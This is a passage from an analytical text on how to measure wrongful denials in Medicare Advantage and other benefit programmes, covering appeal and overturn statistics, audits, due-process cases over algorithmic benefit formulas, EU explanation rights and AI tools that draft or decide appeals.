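A doctor who has examined the patient has some idea which denials are wrong and is more likely to appeal those. Suppose only 240 of the 1,200 denials were wrong, and doctors and patients appealed 205 of those and 11 of the 960 correct ones. The insurers would report an appeal rate of 18 percent and an overturn rate of 95 percent. They would report the same rates if 1,140 denials were wrong and people had chosen which ones to appeal at random.

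Patients don't decide at random whether to appeal, so the true share of denials that were wrongful is probably below 95 percent. It is hard to say how far below, because many patients with strong cases also don't appeal, often for reasons unrelated to the merits.

A reversal may also rest on evidence that the insurer did not have at first. AHIP, the health insurers' trade association, said in response to the inspector general that doctors' offices often supply missing information on appeal. It also said that some denials are administrative, such as those for a provider outside the network (Becker's, *Health plans challenge OIG's MA post-acute findings*).

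If the patient met the rules all along, the denial was a false denial, whoever left out the document. But better reviewers can't prevent denials caused by missing documents, so those denials need a different remedy. It can also be hard to tell from an insurer's records whether a document was missing or the reviewer made a mistake. HHS OIG's 2022 study described an 81-year-old with cancer of the lining of the uterus whose insurer refused a CT scan. Her doctor sent more information and appealed, and the insurer approved the scan five weeks after the original request. The study's physicians found that the original request had already contained enough to justify the scan, although the records make it look like a case of late documents.

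Finally, a Medicare Advantage insurer may reverse a denial it still believes was correct, to avoid the automatic independent review and the risk to its quality rating. KFF suggests that insurers may sometimes prefer to reverse the denial.

The incentive is easy to work out. Let S be the cost of the stay, L the value the insurer places on the damage to its rating, and q the probability that the independent reviewer would side with the patient. Giving in costs S. Upholding the denial costs q × (S + L) on average, so giving in is cheaper when

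q > S / (S + L).

An insurer that put the damage at $48,000, an invented figure, would approve a $16,000 nursing stay on appeal whenever the patient had more than a 25 percent chance of winning. Among patients right at that threshold, three out of four would have lost. The insurer could still save money by refusing all of them at the start, because most would never appeal. An insurer could therefore have a very high overturn rate without thinking its denials were mistakes.

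### Rehabilitation and long-term hospitals

The HHS Office of Inspector General's companion report, *The Three Largest Medicare Advantage Organizations Denied Requests for Long-Term Acute Care*, covers two costlier kinds of post-acute care. Inpatient rehabilitation facilities offer intensive therapy, for example after a stroke. Long-term care hospitals treat patients with several serious conditions, usually for more than 25 days. According to the report, the same 19 insurers reversed far fewer denials of these kinds of care. The table combines the report's figures with denial and appeal rates from KFF.

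| | Nursing facility | Rehabilitation facility | Long-term hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests denied | 12% | 54% | 65% |
| Denials appealed | 18% | 31% | 36% |
| Appealed denials reversed | 95% | 43% | 36% |
| Share of denials that were wrong | 17–99% | 13–82% | 13–77% |
| Reversals per 10,000 requests | 205 | 720 | 842 |

The ranges depend on the same assumptions as before. They overlap so much that nobody can tell from these data which kind of denial was wrong most often.

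Nursing-facility denials had by far the highest overturn rate, but insurers denied a much larger share of requests for the other services. As a result, a patient requesting a long-term hospital was about four times as likely as one requesting a nursing facility to be denied and then win on appeal. A regulator that ranked the services by overturn rate would therefore get the opposite order from ranking them by reversals per request.

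The overturn rates may be low because more of the denials were correct, since rehabilitation facilities have stricter admission rules. They may also be low because conceding costs more. The average stay cost traditional Medicare $24,000 in a rehabilitation facility and $43,000 in a long-term hospital. The insurer in the earlier example would concede a long-term hospital stay only if the patient had at least a 47 percent chance of winning before the independent reviewer. The pattern therefore fits with insurers conceding when it is cheap, but doesn't prove that they do.

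### Differences among insurers and contractors

naviHealth denied 14 percent of the nursing-facility requests it handled, which were half of the total. Insurers that did the work themselves denied 11 percent, and other contractors denied 9 percent. On these figures, naviHealth issued about 700 of the 1,200 denials in the example. If its denials drew appeals at the average rate of 18 percent, between 17 and more than 99 percent of them were wrong, which is almost the same range as for all the insurers together.

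The 97 percent figure does at least show that the insurers seldom defended naviHealth's decisions. HHS OIG questioned whether insurers train and supervise their contractors properly. That concern is reasonable at either end of the range, because either most of the denials were wrong and the contractor was failing patients, or most were right and the insurers were approving care that did not meet the rules when patients appealed.

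UnitedHealth, whose parent group owns naviHealth, reversed 99.7 percent of its appealed nursing-facility denials, according to the Becker's article *Feds shed light on Medicare Advantage post-acute care denials*. Even if nearly all the appeals had merit, a careful reviewer would probably uphold more than three denials in a thousand. A policy of approving almost everyone who appealed would produce a reversal rate this high.

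Insurers' overturn rates for rehabilitation facility denials ranged from 14 to 86 percent. An insurer with a low overturn rate might make accurate denials, or its appeals department might rarely correct mistakes. The denial rate doesn't show which is true. CVS denied 51 percent of rehabilitation requests and reversed more than 80 percent of the denials that patients appealed. Both figures look bad, but if CVS had upheld all the appealed denials, its overturn rate would have been zero and its patients would have been worse off.

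Insurers refused 40 percent of nursing-facility requests for people who already lived in a nursing home, compared with 11 percent for everyone else. According to LeadingAge, some insurers thought these patients could return to their nursing home and get occasional skilled care there, while others doubted that people with severe conditions, such as cognitive impairment, could take part in daily therapy. Either reason could be right for a particular patient, and denying the request for either reason saves the insurer money.

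For-profit plans denied 13 percent of requests and non-profit plans denied 8 percent. The Medicare Rights Center's *Medicare Advantage Plans Often Inappropriately Deny Access to Skilled Nursing Care* quotes the inspector general as saying that financial incentives may partly explain the gap. Differences between the plans' members could also explain some of it.

Even a denial that the insurer reverses can do harm, since 17 percent of the patients who appealed waited ten days or more for an answer.

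### KFF's figures for 2024 and 2025

Nursing stays are a small part of what insurers review. KFF counted 52.8 million Medicare Advantage decisions on requests for all services in 2024. Insurers denied 7.7 percent of the requests at least in part, and patients or doctors appealed 11.5 percent of those denials. Insurers reversed 80.7 percent of the appealed denials at least in part, or about 380,000. By the formula above, between 9 and 98 percent of all the denials were wrong.

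Partial decisions make these figures harder to interpret. About a quarter of the denials were partial, such as when the insurer approved 10 therapy sessions but the doctor had asked for 14. If the insurer then allowed 12 on appeal, the case would count as overturned, even though the insurer would still be refusing two.

The trend in appeals is weak evidence about the denials that nobody appeals. Between 2019 and 2024, the share of denials that people appealed rose from 7.5 to 11.5 percent. If people had been appealing only the strongest cases, the additional appeals should have been weaker, and the overturn rate should have fallen noticeably. Instead, it stayed above 80 percent every year. This suggests that some of the denials people had previously let stand were also winnable. But the rate may also have stayed high because the mix of services changed or because insurers became more willing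 to reverse denials.

Insurers' denial rates are also less comparable than they look, because some insurers require approval for many more services than others.

| Insurer, 2024 | Requests per member | Denial rate | Denials per 100 members |
|---|---|---|---|
| UnitedHealth | 1.0 | 12.8% | 13 |
| Humana | 2.2 | 5.8% | 13 |
| Elevance | 3.0 | 4.2% | 13 |
| Centene | 2.9 | 12.3% | 36 |

UnitedHealth's denial rate was three times Elevance's, yet the two issued about the same number of denials per member. Elevance required doctors to seek approval in many cases that it then approved, which lowered its denial rate but took up doctors' time.

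In 2026, insurers had to post some of their prior authorization figures on their websites for the first time. KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) collected the 2025 figures for the largest insurers in three markets: Medicare Advantage, Medicaid, and the private plans that individuals buy through HealthCare.gov.

| 2025, non-urgent requests | Medicare Advantage | Medicaid plans | HealthCare.gov plans |
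|---|---|---|---|
| Requests denied | 12% | 14% | 18% |
| Appealed denials reversed | 67% | 47% | 43% |

These figures can't give a range like the ones above, because insurers did not have to report how many people appealed.

KFF calculated Medicare Advantage denial and reversal rates differently for 2024 and 2025, so the rise in denials from 7.7 to 12 percent of requests and the drop in reversals may not mean that insurers became stricter. For 2024, KFF divided all denials by all requests. For 2025, it had only percentages from most insurers, so it took an average weighted by each insurer's membership.

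Weighting by membership instead of requests can change the combined denial rate considerably. Suppose two insurers have equal membership and the rates shown in the table for UnitedHealth and Elevance. Dividing all denials by all requests gives a combined denial rate of 6.4 percent, because Elevance, which has the lower denial rate, receives three-quarters of the requests. Averaging the two rates by membership gives 8.5 percent for the same decisions.

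Weighting by membership affects the appeal figures in the same way. Kaiser Permanente reversed 40 percent of appealed denials in 2025, which lowers that year's average in proportion to its membership. It would hardly affect an average weighted by the number of appeals, because in 2024 its members made few requests and appealed only 1.6 percent of denials.

The 2025 overturn rates also leave out urgent requests, which few insurers reported. A request for a patient waiting in hospital for a nursing bed may well be urgent, so the rates could be missing many of the appeals that insurers almost always grant. The rates also cover only the six largest insurers whose reports KFF could find, which together cover 69 percent of Medicare Advantage members.

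Comparing the three markets within 2025 avoids most of these problems, and Medicare Advantage still has the highest overturn rate. One reason may be that Medicare Advantage insurers must automatically send denials they uphold to an independent reviewer, while Medicaid and HealthCare.gov plans have to do so only if the patient takes a further step. According to KFF, the inspector general has suggested that automatic review leads Medicare Advantage insurers to look more closely at their denials on the first appeal. If so, their reversals are better evidence of error than reversals in the other markets, but they are worse evidence if the insurers are reversing denials to protect their ratings.

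Centene's results fit either explanation. It reversed more than 90 percent of appealed denials in Medicare Advantage but only 54 percent on HealthCare.gov. UnitedHealth's results fit less well because it reversed 81 percent in Medicaid without any automatic review. Success rates also vary by service. When Medicare itself required prior authorization in 2022, patients and suppliers won 64 percent of appeals over medical equipment but only 22 percent over certain hospital outpatient services.

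### What a direct audit found

To learn about denials that nobody appealed, someone has to examine a sample of them. For its 2022 study, HHS OIG randomly sampled 250 denied prior authorization requests from 15 of the largest insurers. Three were ineligible. Coding experts checked the other 247, and physicians read the medical records when a case required clinical judgment.

An estimated 13.3 percent of the denials met Medicare's rules, with a margin of error from 8.9 to 19.3 percent. In a separate sample of refused payments for care patients had already received, the share was 18 percent. Staff mistakes and faulty software caused most of these wrongful refusals.

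The audit covered a week in June 2019, so it can be compared with that year's appeals. People appealed 7.5 percent of denials in 2019, and insurers reversed more than eight in ten of those. The appeal data alone is consistent with any error rate from about 6 percent to about 98 percent. The audit's error rate of 13.3 percent is close to the bottom of that range. Treating the overturn rate as the error rate would have overestimated the errors about sixfold.

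The audit also found many wrongful denials that appeals had missed. Insurers had reversed only about a fifth of the wrongful denials in the sample within three months, but they reversed every one that someone had appealed.

The same figures offer some evidence that a reversal does not always correct an error. Insurers reversed about 6 percent of all their denials on appeal in 2019. In the audit, 2.8 percent of denials were both wrong and later reversed. Taken at face value, these figures mean that about half of all reversals went to patients whom the auditors would also have refused. Documents that arrived after the denial, or concessions that cost insurers little, could explain that. The comparison is rough because it sets one week at 15 insurers against a full year at all insurers, and the margin of error on the 2.8 percent extends up to 5.7 percent.

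The audit's method probably led it to underestimate wrongful denials. The auditors normally accepted a denial as correct if the first physician thought the care was unnecessary, but they called a denial wrong only if a panel of three agreed with the first physician that the care was necessary. The auditors also asked insurers to explain each denial, and reviewers who know the insurer's reasons may be more inclined to agree with the denial.

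The 13.3 percent figure also can't be used as the error rate for nursing-facility denials, because it is an average across services ranging from walkers to brain scans and predates the 2024 restrictions on insurers' use of their own criteria. LeadingAge reports that the inspector general plans to examine a sample of post-acute case files, which would give a much better estimate.

In independent medical reviews, such as the New York and California appeals described earlier, the reviewer has no stake in the cost of the care, so a reversal is a judgment on the case and not a concession. But the cases are even less typical of denials overall than those in an insurer's own appeals. In the nursing-facility example, the insurers reversed 205 of 216 denials themselves, which left 11 for the independent reviewer. If the reviewer reversed five of those, the overturn rate would be 45 percent, but it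 would be based on fewer than one in a hundred of the original denials.

None of these sources covers false approvals, since nobody appeals those. AHIP answered the inspector general's 2026 reports by citing a 2018 audit from the same office, which estimated from a sample that Medicare had paid rehabilitation facilities $5.7 billion for unnecessary or unreasonable care. That audit covered traditional Medicare, which rarely requires approval in advance, so it can't be used to estimate how many false approvals Medicare Advantage insurers make. It does show that auditors can check approvals in much the same way as denials.

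### The alleged 90 percent error rate

The best-known error rate in this field comes from a lawsuit over nH Predict, the naviHealth tool that estimates how long a patient will need care. The *Class Action Complaint* (2023), filed by the estates of two UnitedHealth members, alleges that the company knew the model had "a 90% error rate". It also alleges that only about 0.2 percent of members appeal. The *First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2024) repeats both figures.

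The 90 percent figure is an overturn rate, but press accounts of the complaint differ on what it measures. BenefitsPRO (2023) describes it as the share of denials that federal administrative law judges reverse, Healthcare Dive as the share overturned after an appeal, and The Hospitalist as the share reversed after review by a medical professional.

The complaint's figures imply that people would appeal 20 of every 10,000 denials and win 18 of those appeals. Those results don't show whether the other 9,980 denials were correct, so the number of wrongful denials could be anywhere from 18 to 9,998.

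If the 90 percent refers to the judges' decisions, the cases are even more unusual, because the insurer and the independent reviewer had both already rejected the appeals. Losing nine out of ten cases at that stage would reflect very badly on both, but the figure would cover only the few patients who kept going after three refusals.

The 0.2 percent figure also looks doubtful for Medicare Advantage. Across all insurers, people appealed 7.5 percent of prior authorization denials in 2019 and 18 percent of denials for nursing-facility admissions in 2024. Even Kaiser Permanente, with the lowest rate among the large insurers in 2024, was at 1.6 percent. Patients may appeal less often when an insurer cuts off care they are already receiving, the main issue in the lawsuit, but the gap is very wide.

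The figure also isn't the model's error rate. nH Predict projects a number of days, so measuring how often it is wrong would require comparing its projections with the number of days for which each patient qualified, including all the patients whose care the insurer never tried to end. Suppose the tool made projections for 1,000 patients, UnitedHealth ended coverage early for 100 of them, ten appealed and nine won. Researchers could learn nothing from the nine successful appeals about the 900 patients who kept their coverage, and not much about the 90 who didn't appeal.

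If the tool plays no part in coverage decisions, as UnitedHealth maintains, the reversals reflect mistakes by the company's staff. Otherwise, they reflect the mistakes of the staff and the tool together. Either way, the 90 percent figure doesn't describe the tool alone. The tool's projections could still be very poor, and the company could show how accurate they are by publishing them next to independent clinicians' judgments of what each patient needed.

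### An audit that would measure both errors

To measure both errors, an audit would need random samples of denials and approvals, and reviewers who decided each case again without knowing what had happened to it. Suppose auditors took 400 of each from the 10,000 nursing-facility requests and got the following results, which are invented.

| | Denials | Approvals |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 1,200 | 8,800 |
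| Sampled | 400 | 400 |
| Wrong in the sample | 120 (30%) | 20 (5%) |
| Estimated total wrong | 360 | 440 |

The auditors could now fill in all four cells of the table of correct and wrong decisions and calculate two error rates that no analysis of appeals could produce. The insurers would have wrongly refused 360 of the 8,720 eligible patients, a false-denial rate of about 4 percent. They would have wrongly approved 440 of the 1,280 ineligible patients, or 34 percent.

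The estimate of false approvals would be less precise than the estimate of false denials, because each sampled approval represents 22 requests and each sampled denial represents only three. The false approval estimate could easily be off by 180 either way, compared with about 45 for false denials. Checking 1,600 approvals instead of 400 would reduce the 180 to about 85.

The samples should include requests that a list of denials would leave out, such as those that doctors withdrew or the insurer closed because a document was missing. Otherwise, an insurer could improve its results by relabelling denials. For partial denials, auditors should count the days or sessions that the insurer wrongly refused.

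Blind review means removing the insurer's decision, its reasons and any software recommendation from the file, and mixing approvals and denials in one queue. Two clinicians should judge each file separately, with a third to settle disagreements. Unlike in the 2022 study, the procedure should be the same whichever way the first clinician leans. The auditors should publish how often the first two clinicians disagreed. If they disagreed on a quarter of the files, part of what looked like insurer error would be uncertainty about what the rules require.

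Someone has to decide in advance which rules the reviewers apply. For Medicare Advantage, they should apply Medicare's own rules and use an insurer's internal criteria only where the law permits.

To account for missing documents, reviewers could judge each denied request twice, first from the file as it stood on the day of the decision and then from the complete medical record.

| Qualifies on the original file | Qualifies on the full record | What happened |
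|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | The insurer misjudged evidence it had |
| No | Yes | The patient qualified, but the evidence was missing |
| No | No | The denial was correct |
| Yes | No | The denial was correct, but the insurer could not have known it from the file |

This would test AHIP's explanation directly. If most false denials fell in the second row, insurers and doctors should improve how they exchange records. If most fell in the first row, insurers should look at their reviewers and software.

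An insurer that uses a predictive score could learn more by auditing extra cases just below its threshold. At the costs used earlier, $10,000 for a false approval and $40,000 for a false denial, it should approve anyone with at least a 20 percent chance of qualifying. If auditors found, without waiting for appeals, that 35 percent of the patients just below the threshold qualified, the threshold would be too high for those costs.

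CMS already samples denials in its annual audits of insurers, but according to HHS OIG, it did not use the samples to calculate a rate of wrongful denials. The agency has since concentrated on collecting more figures from insurers. A rule it proposed in 2026 would make them publish the number of requests and appeals and the share of requests still denied after appeal, though not broken down by service. Anyone could then calculate the ranges for each insurer, but the ranges would stay about as wide as they are now because most patients would still not appeal.

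## Giving a claimant reasons and a workable appeal

Few patients appeal a denial. An appeal helps only a claimant who hears about the decision, understands it well enough to answer it and can wait for the result.

### What a person needs to contest a decision

The claimant first needs notice early enough to act on it. Teddy Broe said that Michigan's fraud notices went to an online account he no longer used. Software can send thousands of such notices in a day and record them all as delivered.

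A claimant also needs the actual reason for the decision. A predictive model may produce only a score, while a language model can write a fluent justification for almost any denial, whether or not it matches the real cause. Suppose an insurer's software refuses nursing care because the intake form left out a patient's two recent falls, and a second program writes her a letter about how far she can walk. Her doctor will send evidence about her walking instead of the falls, and the appeal may fail too.

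If the insurer showed her the evidence it had used, she could see that the falls were missing. A claimant can often spot a wrong date, wage or diagnosis faster than a reviewer can.

Whoever hears the appeal must be free to reach a different result. An official who has to apply the same formula can correct the facts that went into it, but can't help the claimant if the formula is wrong.

The benefit may also have to continue during the appeal, since someone who loses her home carer could be in an institution by the time she wins. Federal Medicaid rules generally require ten days' notice of a cut, and services continue if the claimant asks for a hearing before the cut takes effect. The state may try to recover the cost if she loses, which probably deters some people with good cases.

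### The test in Mathews v. Eldridge

The US Constitution forbids the government to take someone's property without due process of law, and courts treat benefits a person already receives as property. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the Supreme Court held that a welfare agency must offer a hearing before it stops someone's payments. Six years later, the court considered whether the same rule applied to disability benefits.

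The U.S. Supreme Court's *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976) concerned a worker who had received disability benefits for several years. A state agency read his questionnaire and two medical reports, then told him it thought his disability had ended. Eldridge disputed one description of his condition and said the agency already had enough evidence that he was disabled. The agency ended his benefits and offered to reconsider if he asked within six months. He sued instead, arguing that he should have had a hearing before the benefits ended.

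The court ruled against him after weighing three factors:

- the private interest that the decision affects
- the risk of error under the existing procedure, and how much another safeguard would probably reduce it
- the government's interest, including the cost of the safeguard

The Supreme Court thought that a disabled worker probably needed the payments less than a welfare recipient did, because eligibility for disability benefits did not depend on poverty. It also expected doctors' reports to settle most cases, so a hearing would add little. Hearings for everyone who asked would be expensive, and Eldridge could still get one later, with back pay if he won.

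The government won, but the ruling relied on protections that automated systems often lack. Before the payments stopped, Eldridge could see all the information the agency had used, learn its reasons and respond to them. An agency that hides its formula has a much weaker case for the same ruling.

### Idaho's budget formula

Idaho's Medicaid programme pays for help that lets adults with developmental disabilities live at home. *K W et al v. Armstrong et al*, from the U.S. District Court for the District of Idaho, describes how assessors gather information about each person every year and software turns it into a budget. The person's services cannot cost more than that budget unless they win an appeal.

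In July 2011 the state changed the formula, and many budgets fell. The notices gave the new amount without explaining why it had dropped, according to a summary of the Ninth Circuit's *K.W. v. Armstrong* (2015). The claimants' complaint, quoted by Courthouse News, alleged cuts of up to 42 percent.

A simplified example shows why the missing reason mattered. Suppose the formula starts at $20,000, adds $6,000 for someone who needs help with eating and adds $9,000 for someone who cannot be alone at night. A woman with both needs gets $35,000. If the state lowers the night-time amount to $3,000, her budget falls to $29,000 although nothing about her has changed. From the total alone, she cannot tell whether the assessor made a mistake or the state changed the formula. She could check for a mistake by reading the assessor's answers, but she would need to see the formula to discover the change.

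Idaho called its formula a trade secret and refused to release it until the lawsuit forced it to, according to the ACLU of Idaho's *ACLU Seeks Statewide Due Process Protections*. Richard Eppink, the civil liberties lawyer who led the case, later said the state had thrown out about two-thirds of its records because of errors and built the formula from the rest. Disclosure alone did not give people a workable appeal. The ACLU said the hearing system made it virtually impossible to change a budget, even for someone who could show a problem with the formula.

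The three factors in *Mathews* weigh more heavily for these claimants than they did for Eldridge. The claimants had low incomes and depended on the help to stay out of institutions, and back pay could not replace months of missed care. The risk of error was also high, because they could not see how the state had used the evidence. The government's burden depends on which safeguard the court considers.

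Suppose the state cuts 1,000 budgets and 200 of the cuts are wrong. The figures below are invented.

| Safeguard | Total cost | Wrongful cuts prevented | Cost per wrongful cut prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Send everyone the reasons and the assessor's answers | $20,000 | 100 | $200 |
| Then hold a hearing for all 1,000 people | $1,500,000 | 50 more | $30,000 |
| Or hold hearings only for the 150 who still object | $225,000 | 50 more | $4,500 |

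The letter costs so little that leaving it out would be hard to justify. Keeping the old budgets in place during the hearings would cost more, because it would also delay cuts that are correct.

In 2014 a federal judge let the case proceed as a class action and halted the cuts. The injunction restored an estimated $16 million in assistance, according to the ACLU of Idaho's *Injunction will restore over $16 million in assistance to adults*. In March 2016 the judge held that the state "arbitrarily deprives participants of their property rights" and ordered substantial new safeguards, according to the ACLU of Idaho's *Ruling Mandates Important Protections for Due Process Rights of Idahoans*.

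A settlement followed, summarised in the National Law Review's *Settlement Expands Developmental Disabilities Benefits in Idaho*. It let people copy their assessment, including the booklet the assessor fills in. It also required better explanations of changes in notices and a written standard for what someone must show to get a higher budget. That standard gives the person hearing an appeal a reason to depart from the formula.

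Idaho also agreed to develop a new system, but the secrecy problem returned when it considered an assessment tool whose publisher bars Medicaid recipients from reading the manual. The state asked the court for permission to enforce that ban. A federal magistrate judge refused, writing that keeping the manual from claimants even during appeals "defies logic", according to the ACLU of Idaho's *Judge Rules Against Idaho Medicaid Program* (2023). A deployer that buys software under such terms may be promising the vendor secrecy that the Constitution does not allow.

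According to the ACLU of Idaho's *K.W. v. Armstrong*, the state has still not put a fair new system in place. In 2024, 12 years after the claimants sued, the court appointed a special master to speed up the work.

### Arkansas's care hours

Arkansas used to let nurses decide how many hours of home care a disabled person needed, but then switched to an algorithm. Two of the people whose care the state reduced were Bradley Ledgerwood, who has cerebral palsy, and Ethel Jacobs, who has Alzheimer's disease, according to an order by federal judge Marshall. In a separate state case, claimants said the change had cut their hours by an average of 43 percent. Some nurses may have been too generous, so that figure does not show how many of the cuts were wrong. But a mistaken cut of that size could leave someone without help to eat or get out of bed.

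The litigation revealed errors in the software, including a miscoding of cerebral palsy that gave hundreds of people the wrong number of hours, usually too few. Someone who knew only her new total could hardly have discovered this, and correcting her own file would not have helped the others.

In *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood* (2017), the Arkansas Supreme Court upheld a temporary order that blocked the new system. The claimants mainly argued that the department had not given the public proper notice of the rule that introduced the algorithm, which is close to Citron's objection to agencies making policy in code. They could therefore win without proving that any particular person's hours were wrong. But a state that loses on this ground can adopt a similar rule again with better notice.

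After 2018, Arkansas replaced the algorithm with a simpler one that was easier to understand but left claimants with less protection while they contested its decisions. According to *Medicaid Home-Based Care*, an account by the claimants' lawyers, the new system found 30 percent of people on the programme entirely ineligible, and many lost their care before they could appeal. The lawyers say they had warned the state more than 20 times that this was illegal.

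### European rights to an explanation

In Europe, a claimant can ask for an explanation under the GDPR, the data protection law whose limits on automated decisions were at issue in the SCHUFA case. Companies and courts long disagreed about how much companies had to explain. The Court of Justice of the European Union settled much of that in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025).

A mobile phone company refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet rated her a poor risk. When she asked why, the agency gave her information suggesting that her credit was very good. It said it had given certain social and demographic data equal weight, and that trade secrecy protected the rest. An expert appointed by an Austrian court thought she should receive the mathematical formula, the value the agency assigned her for each factor, and a list of other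 people's scores for comparison.

The EU court required the company to explain, in terms she could understand, the procedure and principles it had "actually applied" to her data. A company must explain even a complicated system, but a formula or a full technical description would not be enough, because few people could use it. The court suggested that telling her how far different data would have changed the result might be enough.

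For the woman in the Idaho example, such an explanation could be that her budget would have been $6,000 higher under last year's formula. She would then know what to contest. She might not if the explanation covered only her own data, because changing her answers would not show that the state had lowered an amount for everyone.

The ruling also limits trade secrecy. A company that wants to withhold information as a trade secret must give it to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the company's interests against the claimant's. National law cannot require that the trade secret always prevail. This seems better than either side's preferred rule, because an official can check the formula even if the claimant never sees it. But the claimant still has to ask, and the authority needs someone who can read the model.

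The GDPR right covers decisions based solely on automated processing. The AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, adds a right that can apply even when a person makes the final decision. Under the European Commission's *Article 86*, a deployer that relies on certain high-risk AI systems must explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. A claimant can request this explanation if the decision has legal or similarly serious effects on her and she considers that it harms her health, safety or fundamental rights. The article applies only where other EU law does not already give her the same right.

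Article 86 has no practical effect yet. The Act has applied in general since August 2, 2026, but the high-risk rules for benefits and similar uses start on December 2, 2027, according to the amended timetable in Holistic AI's *Article 113*. Before the amendment passed, the European Commission's *AI Omnibus Q&A session* (2025) explained that Article 86 might formally apply earlier, but that no deployer would be subject to it until the law classified some systems as high-risk. Public authorities have until August 2030 to bring older systems into line, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026). The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) delayed the high-risk rules, citing late technical standards and slow preparation by national governments.

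The right will also leave gaps. In the European Commission's *Essential Services*, high-risk systems include those that recommend whether to grant unemployment pay, flag benefit applications for investigation or allocate hours of home care. Software that checks whether a health insurance claim is valid falls outside the insurance category, which covers only risk assessment and pricing. A private company deciding claims on behalf of a public authority could still come under the rules for public benefits. Tools like those in Idaho and Arkansas would probably be covered if they counted as AI, but a fixed formula may not count.

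### Appeal levels in Medicare Advantage

US health insurance offers more stages of appeal, though the later ones are slow. The table shows them for someone whose Medicare Advantage insurer refuses to approve care in advance.

| Level | Who decides | How the case gets there |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The insurer, using a different reviewer | The patient or doctor asks |
| 2 | An independent reviewer hired by CMS | Automatically, if the insurer upholds any part of the denial |
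| 3 | The Office of Medicare Hearings and Appeals | The patient asks, and enough money is at stake |
| 4 | The Medicare Appeals Council | The patient or insurer asks |
| 5 | A federal judge | The losing side sues, and a larger sum is at stake |

The insurer must answer an urgent appeal within 72 hours and an ordinary one within 30 days, and the independent reviewer has similar deadlines. The woman with the broken hip could get both decisions in about a week if her case counts as urgent. If it doesn't, she could wait two months, by which time she will have left the hospital. If she paid for a nursing facility herself, she might then win repayment at a third-level hearing. If she went home without care, the hearing cannot make up for the weeks of rehabilitation she missed.

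A patient has a separate, faster appeal when an insurer ends nursing care she is already receiving. She must get at least two days' notice and can go straight to an outside reviewer. That notice can leave her family very little time to collect records, though an insurer that uses projected lengths of stay may have had an expected end date since she arrived.

In WISeR, a denial before treatment cannot be appealed, and the doctor can only resubmit the request to the same vendor. To have anyone else review it, she has to perform the service, submit a bill and have Medicare refuse it.

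This puts money at risk before anyone can question the vendor's judgment. Suppose a treatment pays $10,000 and costs the clinic $7,000 to provide. If the clinic bears the loss when the appeal fails, it should go ahead only if it has more than a 70 percent chance of being paid. A patient with a 60 percent chance would probably win an appeal, but the clinic would not treat her, so there would be nothing to appeal. The clinic could ask her to pay if Medicare does not, which moves the risk to her. Unlimited resubmissions work well when a document is missing, and may well be quicker than an appeal, but they are a poor remedy when the vendor has misread the rules, because the vendor then judges its own reading again.

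### Why few people appeal

In a 2023 KFF survey, most insured adults did not know they had a right to appeal a denial to a government agency or an independent medical expert. In the AMA's surveys, the most common reason doctors give for not appealing is that they expect to lose. Yet Medicare Advantage insurers reverse about four in five appealed denials, although the cases doctors do not appeal may be weaker.

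The amount at stake also seems to matter, since appeal rates for post-acute care rise with the cost of the stay. Hospitals have staff who can file these appeals, and winning one frees a bed, so the pattern may reflect hospitals' interests as much as patients'.

An appeal can take more effort than it is worth, even when the patient is sure to win. If an appeal over the $112 walker takes four hours, a patient who wins recovers $28 per hour of effort and has no walker in the meantime. Small wrongful denials can therefore go uncorrected even if insurers don't make appeals difficult on purpose. Delay can also leave wrongful denials of urgent care uncorrected, because a patient may accept a worse alternative before the appeal is decided.

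### AI that writes appeals

AI can do much of the work of appealing a denial. Several companies offer tools that read a denial letter and a patient's records, find the relevant coverage rule and draft the appeal. Patients who would never have spent four hours writing an appeal might spend ten minutes checking a draft.

The evidence that these tools help is still limited. Claimable, a US company that sells appeals, says that most of its appeals succeed. But its customers chose to appeal, and insurers reverse most appealed denials anyway. In June 2024, the average reversal rate for appealed nursing-facility denials was 95 percent, so a tool with a 90 percent success rate on those denials would be doing slightly worse than average.

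A good tool could even lower the success rate. Suppose an insurer denies 1,000 requests and 400 of the denials are wrong.

| | Without the tool | With the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Appeals | 115 | 400 |
| Successful appeals | 93 | 240 |
| Success rate | 81% | 60% |
| Successful appeals per 1,000 denials | 93 | 240 |

The tool more than doubles the number of people who win. Researchers could measure its effect by offering it to a random half of denied patients and comparing how many in each half eventually got the care. Clinicians should then check whether the patients who got care qualified for it, because a persuasive letter also helps people who do not meet the rules. An insurer that receives many more appeals might start conceding fewer of them or using software to answer them.

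### AI that helps decide appeals

Nevada's tool for unemployment appeals writes rulings for a referee to check. Officials told The Nevada Independent that it could produce a ruling in five minutes, while a person takes between ten minutes and several hours. The referee's check adds 10 to 30 minutes, so a simple appeal might take longer than before. The savings come from complicated cases, where a referee would spend at most half an hour checking a ruling that might once have taken three hours to reach. A quick check is also most likely to miss something in those cases.

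The referee's check is especially important because a court may not correct the referee's mistakes later. *Speed, Accuracy, and Risk* (2024), a law journal article about the tool, notes that a Nevada district court "cannot substitute its own judgment" for the referee's. If the software misreads a worker's testimony about why she left her job and the referee signs the ruling, a judge may have to accept the mistaken account. *Wrong answers, faster*, an opinion article in The Nevada Independent, says that the tool is now in use and that claimants may not know it played a part. A claimant who doesn't know that software drafted the ruling has little reason to check it against the transcript.

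An appeal is supposed to provide a second opinion, but it may not if the model deciding it is similar to the one that made the first decision. If a model wrongly denies 100 eligible people and all of them appeal with the same evidence, a similar model may repeat the errors.

| Who decides the appeals | Wrongful denials corrected | Wrongful denials left |
|---|---|---|
| A reviewer whose mistakes are unrelated to the model's | 90 | 10 |
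| A similar model that repeats 60 percent of the mistakes | 40 | 60 |
| The same model with the same instructions | Close to 0 | Close to 100 |

All three could be right about 90 percent of new claims, so an ordinary accuracy test would not distinguish them. The important measure is how often the second decision-maker is wrong on the cases the first one got wrong.

Buying the second model from another company may not help much. In the Korean cancer-drug tests, models from three companies all tended to approve files with a missing fact. The seven models in the Polish disability study mostly shared the physicians' narrow reading of the rules. Two models can also make the same mistake because the deployer gives them the same faulty coverage policy, or because the first one's reasons influence the second one's decision.

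New evidence should break the pattern and often will, but the models in the Fudan and Nanjing insurance tests frequently got a claim wrong after the facts changed.

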